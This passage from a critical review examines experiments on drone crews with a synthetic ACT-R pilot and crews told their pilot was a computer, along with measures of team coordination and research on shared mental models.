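The designers' descriptions also suggest that the agent represented its own task but little of its teammates' tasks, a limitation that better English would not have fixed. Cooke and Myers listed "representing other minds" among the agent's requirements, alongside reading and typing, and in 2009 that work was still under way. In the 2016 paper, Myers describes the situation model as covering the aircraft, its settings, the waypoints and the aircraft's position relative to them. The closest the agent came to a model of its teammates was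 a record of who owed whom an answer. It could register that the navigator hadn't replied, but not that the navigator was busy replanning the route around a hazard. A human pilot who has flown a few targets knows that the photographer is waiting for the aircraft to reach the right height, and can mention the climb before anyone asks.

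## What changed when an agent took the pilot's role

A pilot that doesn't understand its teammates' work could slow a crew down through its behaviour. The crew might also treat it differently because they know it is a program. Cooke and colleagues first examined the effect of that knowledge in all-human crews. They then put the finished agent in the pilot's role and compared its crews with all-human ones.

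### Crews told that their pilot was a program

Twenty crews of three strangers each flew five missions in an eight-hour session. Every pilot was an ordinary participant sitting in a separate room, but the researchers told the navigator and photographer in ten crews that the pilot was a computer, and told those in the other ten that the pilot was a person at another site. They assigned people at random and changed nothing else, so any reliable difference between the two groups should come from that instruction.

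Crews with a supposed computer had an average mission score of 256, close to the 259 for crews with a remote person. Both groups improved sharply after the first mission. They also exchanged similar numbers of messages, about 109 per mission with the supposed computer and 102 with the remote person, and the experimenters rated their teamwork about equally.

In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) reported a preliminary impression that crews ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely. The final message counts show no sign that anyone ignored it, but they may not reflect terseness because a two-word message counts the same as a long one.

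Cooke and colleagues most emphasize the difference in suggestions, such as telling the pilot to speed up on the way to a target. Crews with a "synthetic" pilot made 696 suggestions and the other crews made 511. The navigator and photographer made more than 90% of them in both groups. The researchers take this as a sign that people feel a greater need to control a machine. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. Averaged over the missions, the difference between the two kinds of crew had a p-value of 0.45, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The size of the gap varied between missions, but this variation was significant only at a lenient 10% threshold, and a few photographers who made unusually many suggestions could have produced it.

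The results on attitudes are firmer. By the last mission, crews with a supposed computer pilot reported less workload on a standard questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand and effort. Their navigators and photographers also agreed more strongly that the pilot was a good team member and that they would want the same pilot again (p = 0.003 and 0.002). The effect is probably real, although these p-values are probably somewhat too small because the analysis treated the two crewmates' ratings of the same pilot as independent.

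Low expectations would explain it, since someone who expects a clumsy program has good reason to be pleased with a pilot who copes with misspellings and half-finished sentences. Cooke and colleagues write that the participants "seemed impressed with the automation". But the pilot was another participant at a keyboard, so the result is poor evidence that people would like an actual program.

### Did they believe it?

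Later, 90% of these navigators and photographers said they had suspected a human, which is a problem for this experiment. Cooke and colleagues reasonably object that the question was leading. It asked about suspicions "at any time", so a yes could mean anything from a passing doubt in the first mission to a settled conviction. It would have helped to ask the other crews whether they had ever suspected a computer. If half of them had also said yes, the 90% would look much less damaging.

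The researchers also reply that the instruction must have had some effect because it produced significant differences. The attitude results support this, but the instruction could have affected participants without convincing them. A photographer who thinks "they say it's a computer, but it's obviously a person" might still rate the pilot differently from one who never heard about a computer. The suspicion matters most for the mission scores. If most participants didn't believe the story, the near-identical averages of 256 and 259 are weak evidence of how teams perform when people believe they are flying with a machine.

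The mission score may also have been too coarse to show a difference. When members of the group later scored these crews target by target, the crews with the supposed computer were less efficient and planned ahead less than the others, so the label may have hurt their performance after all.

The term "human-autonomy team" can be misleading in the later literature. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke use it for crews that were led to believe one member was a computer, although every member was human. Other researchers have used the same deception. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams, some of which believed they had autonomous teammates. In interviews afterwards, people described the teamwork in different themes depending on what the researchers had told them about the team. Studies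 like these examine what people expect from machines, not how any particular machine performs.

### The agent, a novice and a trained pilot

The second experiment used the real agent. Thirty crews flew five missions each. In ten crews the pilot was the ACT-R program, in ten it was an inexperienced participant, and in ten it was a trained member of the research team. The trained pilot followed a script for passing information around the crew, which included asking the navigator and photographer questions so that each item arrived in time for the target. Cooke and colleagues expected the agent's crews to do worst because of "subtle teamwork deficits". They included the trained pilot to see how well a crew might do with a very good synthetic pilot.

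| Average | Agent as pilot | Novice as pilot | Trained researcher as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Process rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries about others' status, first mission to last | 5.5 to 5.8 | 14.2 to 7.4 | 17.9 to 12.7 |
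| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The trained pilot's crews had clearly higher mission scores, efficiency scores and process ratings. The comparison between the agent and the novices is harder to interpret. McNeese and colleagues report that the agent's crews did as well as the all-human control crews at the mission level but processed targets less efficiently.

The mission scores don't quite support saying that the agent's crews did "as well as" the novices' crews. The agent's crews averaged 44 points more, with a p-value of 0.178. Judging from that p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 20 points in the novices' favour to about 110 in the agent's. The experiment makes it unlikely that the agent greatly lowered its crews' mission scores, but it doesn't establish that the two kinds of crew were equal. The novices were also a modest benchmark, because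 they were new to the task and the single-message rule may have held their crews back.

The four missions in which the agent stopped interacting complicate this comparison. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing and filled them in by multiple imputation, a method that estimates missing values from the rest of the data. The average of 293 therefore describes crews whose agent was working. That is reasonable for studying coordination but less so for deciding whether anyone should fly with this agent, since a pilot that goes silent in 4 missions out of 50 is unreliable. Even so, if the imputed scores were close to the others, replacing all four with zero would only lower the average to about 270, still above the novices.

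The agent averaged 608 on the pilot's individual score, much worse than the novices. Its scores also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 289, against 95 for the novices and 68 for the trained pilot. The average and the spread together suggest that the agent flew many missions competently and a few very badly.

### Slower at the target

The agent's crews trailed the novices' crews by 46 points in efficiency. That gap could reflect about 46 more seconds per target, roughly one more missed photograph in every four targets, or a mixture of the two.

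The agent's crews were slower at their targets but did no worse on the mission score, possibly because that score covers the whole flight. They could have made up time between targets or set off fewer alarms, but Cooke and colleagues don't break the score down in enough detail to tell. The mission comparison is also so imprecise that the agent's crews may have been a little worse overall and scored higher in this sample by chance.

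The ranking was similar for surprises. The odds that a crew overcame a roadblock, such as a new target in mid-mission, were about four times as high with the trained pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the agent. If novice crews overcame half of their roadblocks, the trained pilot's crews would have overcome about 81% and the agent's crews about 38%. The difference between the agent and the novices was not statistically significant, though it is in the direction one would expect from a program that can handle a routine but does little to track what its teammates are facing when the routine breaks down. Cooke's 2019 talk describes the conditions as nominal and notes that coordination matters most when they aren't, so the experiment may have favored the agent.

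The process ratings deserve less weight than the other scores because the raters agreed poorly and the ratings are partly circular. Raters gave crews credit for passing the right information in the right order and in time, which is what the trained pilot's script was meant to produce. A high rating for crews with the trained pilot therefore partly confirms that the pilot followed the script. The mission score doesn't have this problem because software calculated it.

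Cooke and colleagues also report that, over the five missions, the trained pilot's crews improved between the first and the fourth, the novices' crews showed no reliable change, and the agent's crews got worse between the first and the fifth. These results don't establish that working with the agent makes a crew worse over time, because the fifth mission was harder than the others and the three trends did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.166).

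The evidence is even weaker for the claim in Cooke's talk that the agent's crews became less efficient over time. In the 2016 figures, their efficiency fell from 846 in the second mission to 777 in the third, then recovered to 868 in a later one, which looks more like a temporary dip than a decline. The tests showed no reliable change over missions or difference in trend between the three kinds of crew.

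The evidence for a trend in the pilots' own scores is much stronger. The agent's score fell between the first and fourth missions while the novices' scores rose, and this difference in trends was significant. The hard mission came after the fourth, so it can't explain the difference.

### Did the agent's crews ask more than they told?

Cooke and colleagues attribute the agent's shortcomings to communication. They write that crews with the agent pulled more information than they pushed and changed little with practice. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2016) repeat this conclusion in *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams*. It rests on the view that team members should anticipate one another's needs by pushing information rather than pulling it, which *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) states plainly.

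The published counts don't fit that description very well. The agent's crews sent the fewest status updates (pushes), but they also made by far the fewest inquiries (pulls). They averaged about 15 updates, fewer than six inquiries and less than one repeated request. If the midpoint between the first and last missions is used as a rough average for inquiries, the agent's crews made about 2.3 updates for every inquiry or repeated request, compared with about 1.7 for the novices' crews and about 1.6 for the trained pilot's crews. By this rough version of the anticipation ratio, the agent's crews did the best of the three.

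Cooke's talk compares only the pilots, and the pattern is the same. The agent sent fewer status updates, positive messages and inquiries than the human pilots did. Cooke concludes on the slide that there was more pulling than pushing, but it would be more accurate to say that the agent sent less of nearly everything.

The researchers could still be right, because their inquiry count may have missed a lot of pulling by the agent's crews. Their coding scheme defines "inquiry" as a question about a teammate's current status, such as the navigator asking the pilot about the fuel. The agent typically asked about the route, such as what came after the current waypoint. The coding scheme for the earlier experiment lists a similar question, a pilot asking the navigator where they are going after a certain waypoint, as an example of "planning". If the coders followed that example, they filed many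 of the agent's questions under planning, which the group's later work counts as a push.

This would only partly rescue the claim. Cooke and colleagues report only the behaviours on which the agent's crews differed reliably from the others, and planning isn't among them. If the agent's crews had asked many more hidden questions, planning should have been included, unless those crews did correspondingly less real planning.

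The lack of change over time is also weaker evidence than it looks. Inquiries fell in the other crews as people learned what their teammates needed, and Cooke and colleagues take the steady rate in the agent's crews as a sign of immature coordination. But the agent's crews started at 5.5 inquiries, already below the 7.4 that the novices' crews reached in their last mission, so the rate had little room to fall. Inquiries can also fall with a machine-like pilot. In *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, a later experiment on training, Johnson, Demir and colleagues found that all three kinds of human-autonomy crew pulled less information over time.

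The trained pilot's crews are the biggest problem for the idea that pushing information is good and pulling it is bad. They made the most inquiries, even in their last mission, and performed best. Their pilot's script called for questions. A question that reaches the navigator before the aircraft needs the answer does little harm, and it can remind someone to send information they forgot. The agent's problem may have been asking too late or about too few things, rather than asking too much.

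### Does a quiet pilot make a quiet crew?

The researchers attribute the slow targets to the way the agent communicates. It keeps track of what it needs in order to fly, but not of what its teammates need, so it doesn't tell them when it is climbing or has reached the right altitude. They have to ask, sometimes more than once, so the team agrees on altitude and airspeed late and the aircraft spends longer over the target. In their account, the navigator and photographer gradually adopt the pilot's habits and volunteer less information themselves. This is called entrainment, in which one member's timing and style of communication changes that of the others. Cooke's talk lists both "failure to anticipate" and entrainment among the main results.

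The chat log in the talk shows how the early steps might look. The photographer writes, "good photo. go on." The pilot doesn't reply, and 42 seconds later the photographer tells it again to go to the next waypoint. Toward the end of the extract, the navigator names the next waypoint, hears nothing from the pilot, and sends the same message again 140 seconds later. The pilot writes only three questions in about ten minutes. A teammate can't tell whether it is turning, is still reading or has stopped working, which was a real possibility in this experiment.

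The agent's silence is well documented, but it is harder to show that it slowed the crews down by making people ask for information. The agent's crews made few inquiries, and repeated requests were rare in all crews. If the counts are per mission, as they appear to be, the agent's crews made about one extra repeated request every four missions. That can't account for a delay of 46 seconds per target, which adds up to about six minutes per mission if there are, say, eight targets.

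People may have waited instead of asking, and message counts wouldn't show this. The agent also lost time in ways that had little to do with anticipation. It read slowly and couldn't work the controls while reading, so a request to climb, sent when the aircraft was already near the target, would have been slow to take effect. If it applied a limit to the wrong waypoint, the crew had to sort out the altitude again.

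The evidence for entrainment is weaker than its place in the talk suggests. The agent's crews sent fewer status updates, but the published totals include the pilot's own. If the three members of a novice crew shared its 19.3 updates equally, the navigator and photographer would have sent about 13 between them. The agent's crews sent 14.9 in total. If the agent sent two of those, its human teammates volunteered as many as they would have with a novice, and the whole difference comes from the pilot. The real split may have been different, but these totals are compatible with no entrainment at all. Separate counts for the navigator and photographer in each mission would be a far better test.

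The agent's falling score is better evidence that the people changed. A program that runs the same rules in every mission shouldn't get worse with practice, and a pilot's score depends partly on teammates who supply the route. If the navigator became slower or less careful, the agent would stray off course more often. This fits entrainment, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people gradually stopped following the templates and went back to writing normally. In the chat log, the navigator sends a target's altitude limits in one message and its speed limits two minutes later, despite the instruction to put everything in one message. Such habits would make messages harder for the agent to interpret, so they would show people failing to adapt to it.

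The trained pilot's crews offer some support for beneficial entrainment. Their mission scores rose between the first mission and the fourth while the pilot's own score stayed level, so the improvement presumably came from the navigator and photographer, or from how the three worked together. Ordinary practice could also explain it, though the novices' crews had just as much practice but did not reliably improve. Even this comparison is tentative, because the test of the mission-score trends was not significant.

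Replacing the agent with a human pilot halfway through the session would distinguish between these explanations. If a navigator who had flown three missions with the agent still volunteered little information to a talkative human pilot, the agent would have changed the navigator's habits. If the navigator immediately began volunteering more, the earlier silence was just a sensible response to a pilot that didn't answer.

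### A machine, or a poor communicator?

The three kinds of pilot differed in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of the pilot being a machine. Besides being a program, the agent differed from a novice because it read slowly, needed tidy sentences, broke down, and wrote messages for only a narrow set of reasons. A human who read slowly and never announced a climb would probably delay a crew too. The trained pilot, unlike the novices, asked for information at the right moments, but also knew the task far better.

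Only the experiment with the supposed computer pilot varied the label by itself. Its mission scores suggest that the label did little harm, but the later target-by-target analysis found worse performance with it. Part of the 46-point efficiency gap between the agent and the novices may therefore come from how people treat a pilot they think is a program. We can't tell how much, because most people in that experiment had doubts about whether the pilot was a computer, and the pilot wrote like a human.

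Cooke and colleagues go further, writing that the trained pilot's crews demonstrate what an "expert" synthetic teammate could achieve, although no program flew with those crews. This inference assumes that navigators and photographers would answer a program's prompts as readily as they answered a researcher's. The inference is reasonable, partly because a program could easily follow a script that tells the pilot what to ask for and when. The agent already chose its messages from a stock of ready-made sentences. Giving the trained pilot's script to the agent and to some of the novices would have shown how much of the 398 came from good timing and how much from the pilot's skill.

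The pilots' individual scores don't separate flying skill from the effect of asking questions. The trained researcher scored 89 points more than the novices, but some of that difference may be due to the questions, because a pilot who asks for the next waypoint in good time is less likely to stray off course.

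## Measuring coordination over time

The trained pilot's questions may have helped because of their timing, which a count of questions doesn't measure. The coders record one message whether the navigator sends the limits for KEL three minutes before the aircraft arrives or 30 seconds after, though in the second case the crew has lost time over the target. Crews that were told their pilot was a computer sent about as many messages as the other crews, but they could have timed them quite differently.

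In *Team coordination dynamics*, Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke (2010) sought a measure of coordination that changes from moment to moment as a crew works. They contrast this approach with "aggregate-static" concepts, which describe a crew by a total or an average, such as how similar its members' knowledge is. Their approach fits the theory of interactive team cognition, because if a team's thinking lies in its communication, researchers have to follow that communication over time.

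### The coordination score

The coordination score uses the three steps that a crew goes through at each target:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

I is the time when the navigator passes on the target information, N is the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate altitude and airspeed, and F is the time when the photographer reports a good photo. If the navigator sends KEL's limits at 0 seconds, the pilot and photographer settle the altitude at 120 seconds, and the photographer reports a good photo at 200 seconds, the score is (200 − 0) / (200 − 120) = 2.5.

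A score above 1 means the information came before the negotiation, the order the task calls for. A score of 1 means they happened at the same moment, and a score below 1 means the crew negotiated first. If the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude at 0 seconds and the navigator's limits arrive at 60 seconds, the score is (200 − 60) / (200 − 0) = 0.7. In that case, the pilot may have agreed to fly above the navigator's ceiling.

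A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better coordination. If the navigator in the first example sends the limits 200 seconds earlier, the score rises from 2.5 to 5 because the crew is planning further ahead. But the score also rises to 5 if the navigator still sends them at 0 seconds and the other two delay their negotiation until 160 seconds, which is a bad habit. The score also doesn't depend on speed, so a crew that takes twice as long over every step still scores 2.5. If the crew gives up on a target, there is no report of a good photo, so some of the worst-coordinated targets get no score.

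The score is therefore more useful as a series of values, one per target, than as a grade. Cooke and colleagues used it this way to compare crews that talked over headsets with crews that typed.

### Voice, text and the Hurst exponent

The chat crews, whose members read messages with a delay, had significantly lower coordination scores than the voice crews. Cooke and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign of different rather than worse coordination.

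The researchers also calculated a Hurst exponent for each crew, which measures how strongly a series tends to persist. At 0.5, a run of high coordination scores doesn't help predict later scores. Closer to 1, high scores tend to follow high scores and low scores tend to follow low ones over long stretches. Below 0.5, high scores tend to be followed by low ones, and low scores by high ones.

The chat crews averaged 0.953 and the voice crews 0.899, so coordination was persistent in both groups and more so in chat. The difference was significant at the 5% level, though the degrees of freedom imply that the test included only 17 of the 20 crews. The voice crews also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.061 against 0.013 for the chat crews, so a few voice crews with unusually loose coordination might account for much of the gap.

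Greater stability didn't bring the chat crews better mission scores, but shorter delays in reading messages were associated with better scores. That result is somewhat shaky because the test appears to treat 40 missions as independent observations, when only ten crews used chat. It also doesn't establish that the delays caused the poor scores, since a crew struggling with its displays will probably also be slow to open its messages.

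### Building a recurrence plot

The coordination score uses only three moments per target, while recurrence analysis searches the whole record of who wrote when for repeated patterns. *Recurrence Plots for the Analysis of Complex Systems* (Marwan et al., 2007) gives the standard account of the method, which scientists also apply to data such as heartbeats.

The drone researchers divided each mission into one-minute slots and gave each member a 1 for any minute in which they sent a message and a 0 for any minute in which they didn't. (They settled on one minute because determinism, the measure explained below, had on average stopped rising by that length.) Here is an invented record of eight minutes:

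| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A joint recurrence plot compares every minute with every later minute and marks the pair if each of the three members was doing the same thing in both. For example, minutes 1 and 4 match because only the navigator wrote in either.

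| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | · | · | X | · | X | · | · |
| **2** | | · | · | X | · | · | X |
| **3** | | | · | · | · | X | · |
| **4** | | | | · | X | · | · |
| **5** | | | | | · | · | X |
| **6** | | | | | | · | · |
| **7** | | | | | | | · |

Two of the seven marks, at 1–4 and 2–5, touch diagonally. A diagonal line means that the crew repeated a sequence. Here, the navigator wrote alone, then the pilot and photographer wrote, and the sequence recurred three minutes later. Each of the other five marks is isolated, which means that one minute's pattern recurred but the patterns before and after it did not.

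Determinism is the share of marks that lie on diagonal lines:

determinism = (sum of l × P(l) over lines of length 2 or more) / (sum of l × P(l) over lines of every length)

P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l, and an isolated mark counts as a line of length 1. The analyst chooses the minimum length, and 2 is the lowest that makes sense. This record has one line of length 2 and five of length 1, so determinism is (2 × 1) / (2 × 1 + 1 × 5) = 2/7, or about 29%.

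Now suppose that the first five minutes stay the same but nobody writes anything in minutes 6, 7 and 8. The plot keeps its diagonal line at 1–4 and 2–5. The three silent minutes match one another, which adds marks at 6–7, 7–8 and 6–8, and the first two of these form a second diagonal line. Four of the five marks are now on lines, so determinism rises to 80%. The crew is no better drilled than before, but the method treats shared silence like any other pattern.

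Chance also produces a good deal of determinism. If three people write at random and independently of one another, each in half of all minutes, determinism averages about 23%. The average rises to about 35% if each writes in 30% of minutes, and to about 53% at 20%. It also rises if they write in nearly every minute. A quieter crew can therefore get a much higher value without repeating any sequence on purpose. Shuffling the minutes of each crew's record and recalculating determinism would give a baseline for that crew, and only the excess over that baseline would be evidence of an ordered exchange.

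### Rigid, unstable and metastable crews

In *Team coordination and effectiveness in human-autonomy teaming*, Demir, Likens and colleagues (2019) applied measures from this family to the experiment with the real agent. They concluded that the agent's crews were rigid, the novices' crews unstable, and the trained pilot's crews "metastable". In *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, Lematta (2019) explains metastability as a lasting balance between stable and unstable behaviour.

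Because the trained pilot's crews also performed best, Demir, Likens and colleagues infer that the best performance goes with moderate stability. In *A conceptual model of team dynamical behaviors and performance in human-autonomy teaming*, Demir, Cooke and Amazeen (2018) draw the relationship as an inverted U, with performance low at both extremes of stability. They base it on the drone crews and on pairs of people who searched for victims in the video game Minecraft. They predict from the curve that practice will make crews more stable until they reach the best level, and that more adaptable agents will make mixed crews less rigid.

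A crew plausibly needs a routine so that it doesn't have to work out every target from scratch, but it also needs to be able to depart from that routine when a new target appears mid-mission. Lematta quotes an earlier report by Cooke's group that describes an apparent trade-off between training a team for repeated precision and training it to adapt.

The researchers illustrated the three types with one crew each. Determinism was 52% for the agent's crew, 34% for the novices' crew and 47% for the trained pilot's crew. The order matches the theory's prediction, but the "metastable" crew is much closer to the rigid one than to the unstable one. More importantly, these are only three of the 30 crews, so they can illustrate the measure but can't support a claim about the groups.

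These determinism values are also close to what crews would produce by writing at random. In three hypothetical crews whose members wrote independently of one another, in 20%, 30% and 23% of minutes respectively, determinism would average about 53%, 35% and 47%. The real crews may well have written more often than that, in which case their determinism does reflect some order. But the agent sent fewer messages of nearly every kind than the human pilots did, and a quieter pilot makes it more likely that the whole crew is silent at once.

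The researchers themselves noted that high determinism in the agent's crew tended to coincide with times when all three members were silent, such as between minutes 30 and 35. Five silent minutes in a row produce ten marks on the plot, nine of them on diagonal lines. It is hard to call this rigid coordination, since the aircraft may have been on a long leg between targets, or two people may have been waiting for a pilot that wasn't answering.

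The curve will appear whenever the group in the middle does best, and here that group had the trained pilot, whose skill and script are enough to explain its high scores regardless of its determinism. Comparing crews of the same kind would be far more informative. If moderate stability is best, the more predictable of the ten novice crews should have outperformed the chaotic ones.

### The same measures in other experiments

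The experiment with the supposed computer pilot offers a partial test, because every crew had an untrained human pilot. In their 2016 report, Cooke and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of crew in determinism (p = 0.230). The recurrence rate, the share of all possible pairs that match, was practically identical (p = 0.975). They also found no significant difference in the Lyapunov exponents they calculated from the coordination scores. These exponents measure how fast two nearly identical situations grow apart, so a high value means unstable coordination.

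This doesn't rule out a difference. The instruction about the pilot accounted for 7.9% of the variation in determinism. Cooke and colleagues call that a small effect, although it is medium by the usual conventions. An experiment of this size would miss such an effect more often than not.

In later work on the same experiment, members of the group concluded that the crews with the supposed computer did have more stable communication. As an example, they compared one of these crews, at 77.6%, with an all-human control crew at 46%. This may differ from the 2016 result because the 2016 analysis coded the sequence of senders and receivers, while the later one coded who wrote in each minute. Both results could be correct, in which case whether a crew counts as more rigid depends on how the analyst codes its messages.

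The two illustrative crews also fit poorly with the inverted U because both were high performers. At 77.6%, one was far more predictable than the agent's crew used as the example of rigidity. A single exception doesn't refute a general tendency, and the researchers do report that predictable crews were less efficient at their targets. But they found a weaker form of this tendency among the control crews too. If those crews were on the unstable side of the curve, becoming more predictable should have helped them. A downward slope in both groups looks more like a sign that predictability is harmful than like an inverted U.

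The published results of the experiment on equipment and agent failures, in which a hidden researcher played the pilot, are also inconsistent. The plots show determinism of 48% for a crew that did well in the last mission and 54% for one that did badly. Higher determinism is supposed to mean more rigid communication, but the accompanying text calls the successful crew the more rigid of the two. This is probably a slip, and the values fit the theory. Even without the contradiction, a difference of six percentage points between two crews would be weak evidence for the theory.

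There is also no fixed boundary between the types. The control crew, at 46% determinism, was the example of less predictable communication, while a crew at 47% in the experiment with the real agent was the example of a healthy balance. The labels are relative to the other crews in the same experiment, so it is hard to use determinism to judge whether a new crew is too rigid or too loose.

### Entropy

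Other members of the group turned to entropy, which measures how varied a crew's behaviour is within a stretch of time:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of time the system spends in each state. If nothing changes for two minutes, entropy is 0. If the system spends one minute in each of two states, entropy is 1 bit, and with 30 seconds in each of four states it is 2 bits. The order of the states does not matter, so switching between two states every second gives the same 1 bit as switching once, halfway through. Entropy therefore measures variety, while determinism measures repetition, and a crew can be high on both or low on both.

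Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, calculate entropy over the previous 120 seconds and update it every second. They describe the system using 39 components in three layers: nine for messages, nine for the aircraft's behaviour and 21 for the crew's controls. A change in any component puts the whole system into a different state. They call a rise in entropy "reorganization", which is slightly too favourable a term because a floundering crew will also pass through many different states.

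In *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) applied the layered method to all-human crews and crews with an agent. They also used it to examine four unplanned agent failures, presumably the four missions in which the agent stopped interacting. A measure that updates every second suits this purpose because it can show when the trouble started and how the rest of the crew reacted, which a score for the whole mission can't.

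Entropy gave different results for the three kinds of crew than recurrence analysis did. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) found the least reorganization in the agent's crews, which agrees with the description of them as rigid. The trained pilot's crews reorganized more in all three layers. The novices' crews changed their controls and aircraft a good deal, but their communication relatively little. In communication, at least, the trained pilot's crews were therefore the most flexible, whereas on the inverted-U account the novices' crews should be the most flexible and the trained pilot's crews should fall between them and the agent's crews.

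The two results could both be true if the novices' messages were unpredictable in timing but limited in variety, which is possible because the measures capture different things. But "flexible" would then have two meanings, and a curve drawn with one wouldn't apply to the other. Low entropy in the agent's crews may also partly reflect how the agent flies rather than how the crew coordinates, because two of the three layers include the pilot's controls and the aircraft.

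The 2023 paper has the most direct test of whether variety is related to performance. In its two Wizard of Oz experiments, with 22 and 30 crews, the crews had to deal with failures. Entropy was higher during failures than in routine flying. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues expected a larger increase in the better crews, reasoning that a controller needs at least as many responses as its surroundings have disturbances, but they did not find this in either experiment. The low, medium and high performers also had similar entropy overall (p = 0.695 in the first experiment). The researchers write in their discussion that the inverted U was "not observed in the current studies".

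How quickly crews reorganized seemed to matter more. The researchers measured the time from the start of a failure until entropy first became extreme, until it peaked, and until it was last extreme. When the pilot behaved abnormally in the first experiment, crews in which the aircraft's entropy changed sooner were more efficient at the target. The correlations were moderate, at about −0.32 to −0.33, and accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation. They may partly reflect overlap between the two measures, because a crew that is slow to get the aircraft to the right height will be late by both.

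The other correlations are less clear. During equipment failures, crews whose aircraft's entropy changed later had slightly higher mission scores, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They tested 192 correlations in that experiment, of which about ten would reach significance by chance. Their published table lists 32, but many are near-duplicates because the three times tend to rise and fall together. They also set the threshold for "extreme" from the failure period itself so that every failure would yield a time, which means that even a crew that hardly reacted gets a reaction time.

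Lematta measured flexibility by counting messages with content or a combination of sender and recipients that the crew hadn't used before. In the failure experiment, high-performing crews sent more of these new messages than middling crews did. This suggests that variety helps, but it doesn't show a point at which more variety starts to hurt.

Researchers are already using these methods outside the drone simulator. *Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* (2025) describes a system for DARPA, the US military's research agency, that applies moving-window entropy to brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, eye movements and speech. The system is meant to give instructors automatic assessments of a team during simulator training. A measure can serve that purpose if it predicts performance, even if no one knows why it does. But an instructor would need to know whether a crew's messages were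 more or less varied than the optimum before advising the crew to vary them more or settle into a steadier pattern.

The inverted U remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the drone experiments haven't established that it describes how crews work. The claim that the agent's crews were less flexible than the trained pilot's has better support, because recurrence analysis and entropy both support it, though much of that rigidity may arise because the agent seldom sends messages. The prediction that more adaptable agents will move crews toward the middle of the curve is easy to test in principle. Researchers could have the same agent announce its climbs and turns, changing nothing else, and see whether its crews' determinism falls and they take their photographs sooner.

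## Shared mental models with an agent

An agent that announces every climb will interrupt the photographer whether or not the photographer needs to know. A good human pilot is more selective, presumably because the pilot has some idea of what the photographer is doing. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) gave the classic account of this ability in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. The theory is that a team coordinates well when its members have similar and accurate models.

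The National Academies committee lists the four kinds of model in the theory as models of the equipment, taskwork, teamwork and teammates. In the drone crew, an equipment model includes knowing that the aircraft takes time to climb. A taskwork model includes the altitude a good photograph needs, and a teamwork model includes knowing that altitude limits come from the navigator. A teammate model is about a particular person, such as a photographer who tends to ask for more height at the last moment.

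When these models overlap, people can act without talking first. Suppose the pilot knows that the photographer's settings for KEL only work above 3,000 feet. The pilot climbs on the way, the photographer expects this and prepares the camera, and neither has to write anything. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus recount in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* that the theory grew out of Cannon-Bowers and Salas's observation that expert teams can often coordinate without communicating.

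In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas suggest that teammates mainly need to understand what information the others require from them, and when, rather than share everything they know. In their example of a fighter crew, the pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but should know when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope, so as to pass it to the flight officer who runs the radar. The paper also separates fixed knowledge, such as facts and procedures, from strategic knowledge of how to respond as a situation changes. Crew members who share the same fixed knowledge may still have different ideas about what to do when a new target appears.

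### Evidence from human teams

Some of the earliest support came from a 1952 study in which Hemphill and Rush gave members of B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice test on the duties of seven crewmates. According to Stout and colleagues, crews whose members scored higher also got better performance ratings. This is weak evidence that the knowledge helped, since bright or conscientious people would probably do well on both.

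Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, measured the models more directly. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulation and compared how the two members of each pair thought the parts of the task, and of the teamwork, were related. Pairs with more similar models later worked together better and performed better. The quality of their teamwork fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance.

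In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. Team cognition had a correlation of 0.38 with performance, after correction for unreliable measurement. A team with above-average cognition would have roughly a 62% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Its correlation with teamwork behaviour was 0.43. Team cognition explained a further 6.8% of the variation in performance after accounting for that behaviour and team cohesion.

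The figure of 0.38 is too high for shared mental models alone, because it includes studies of transactive memory (knowing which teammate knows what). The similarity of members' models correlated with performance at 0.30, and their accuracy at 0.34. Similarity correlated at only 0.25 with objective measures of performance, such as the drone crew's mission score.

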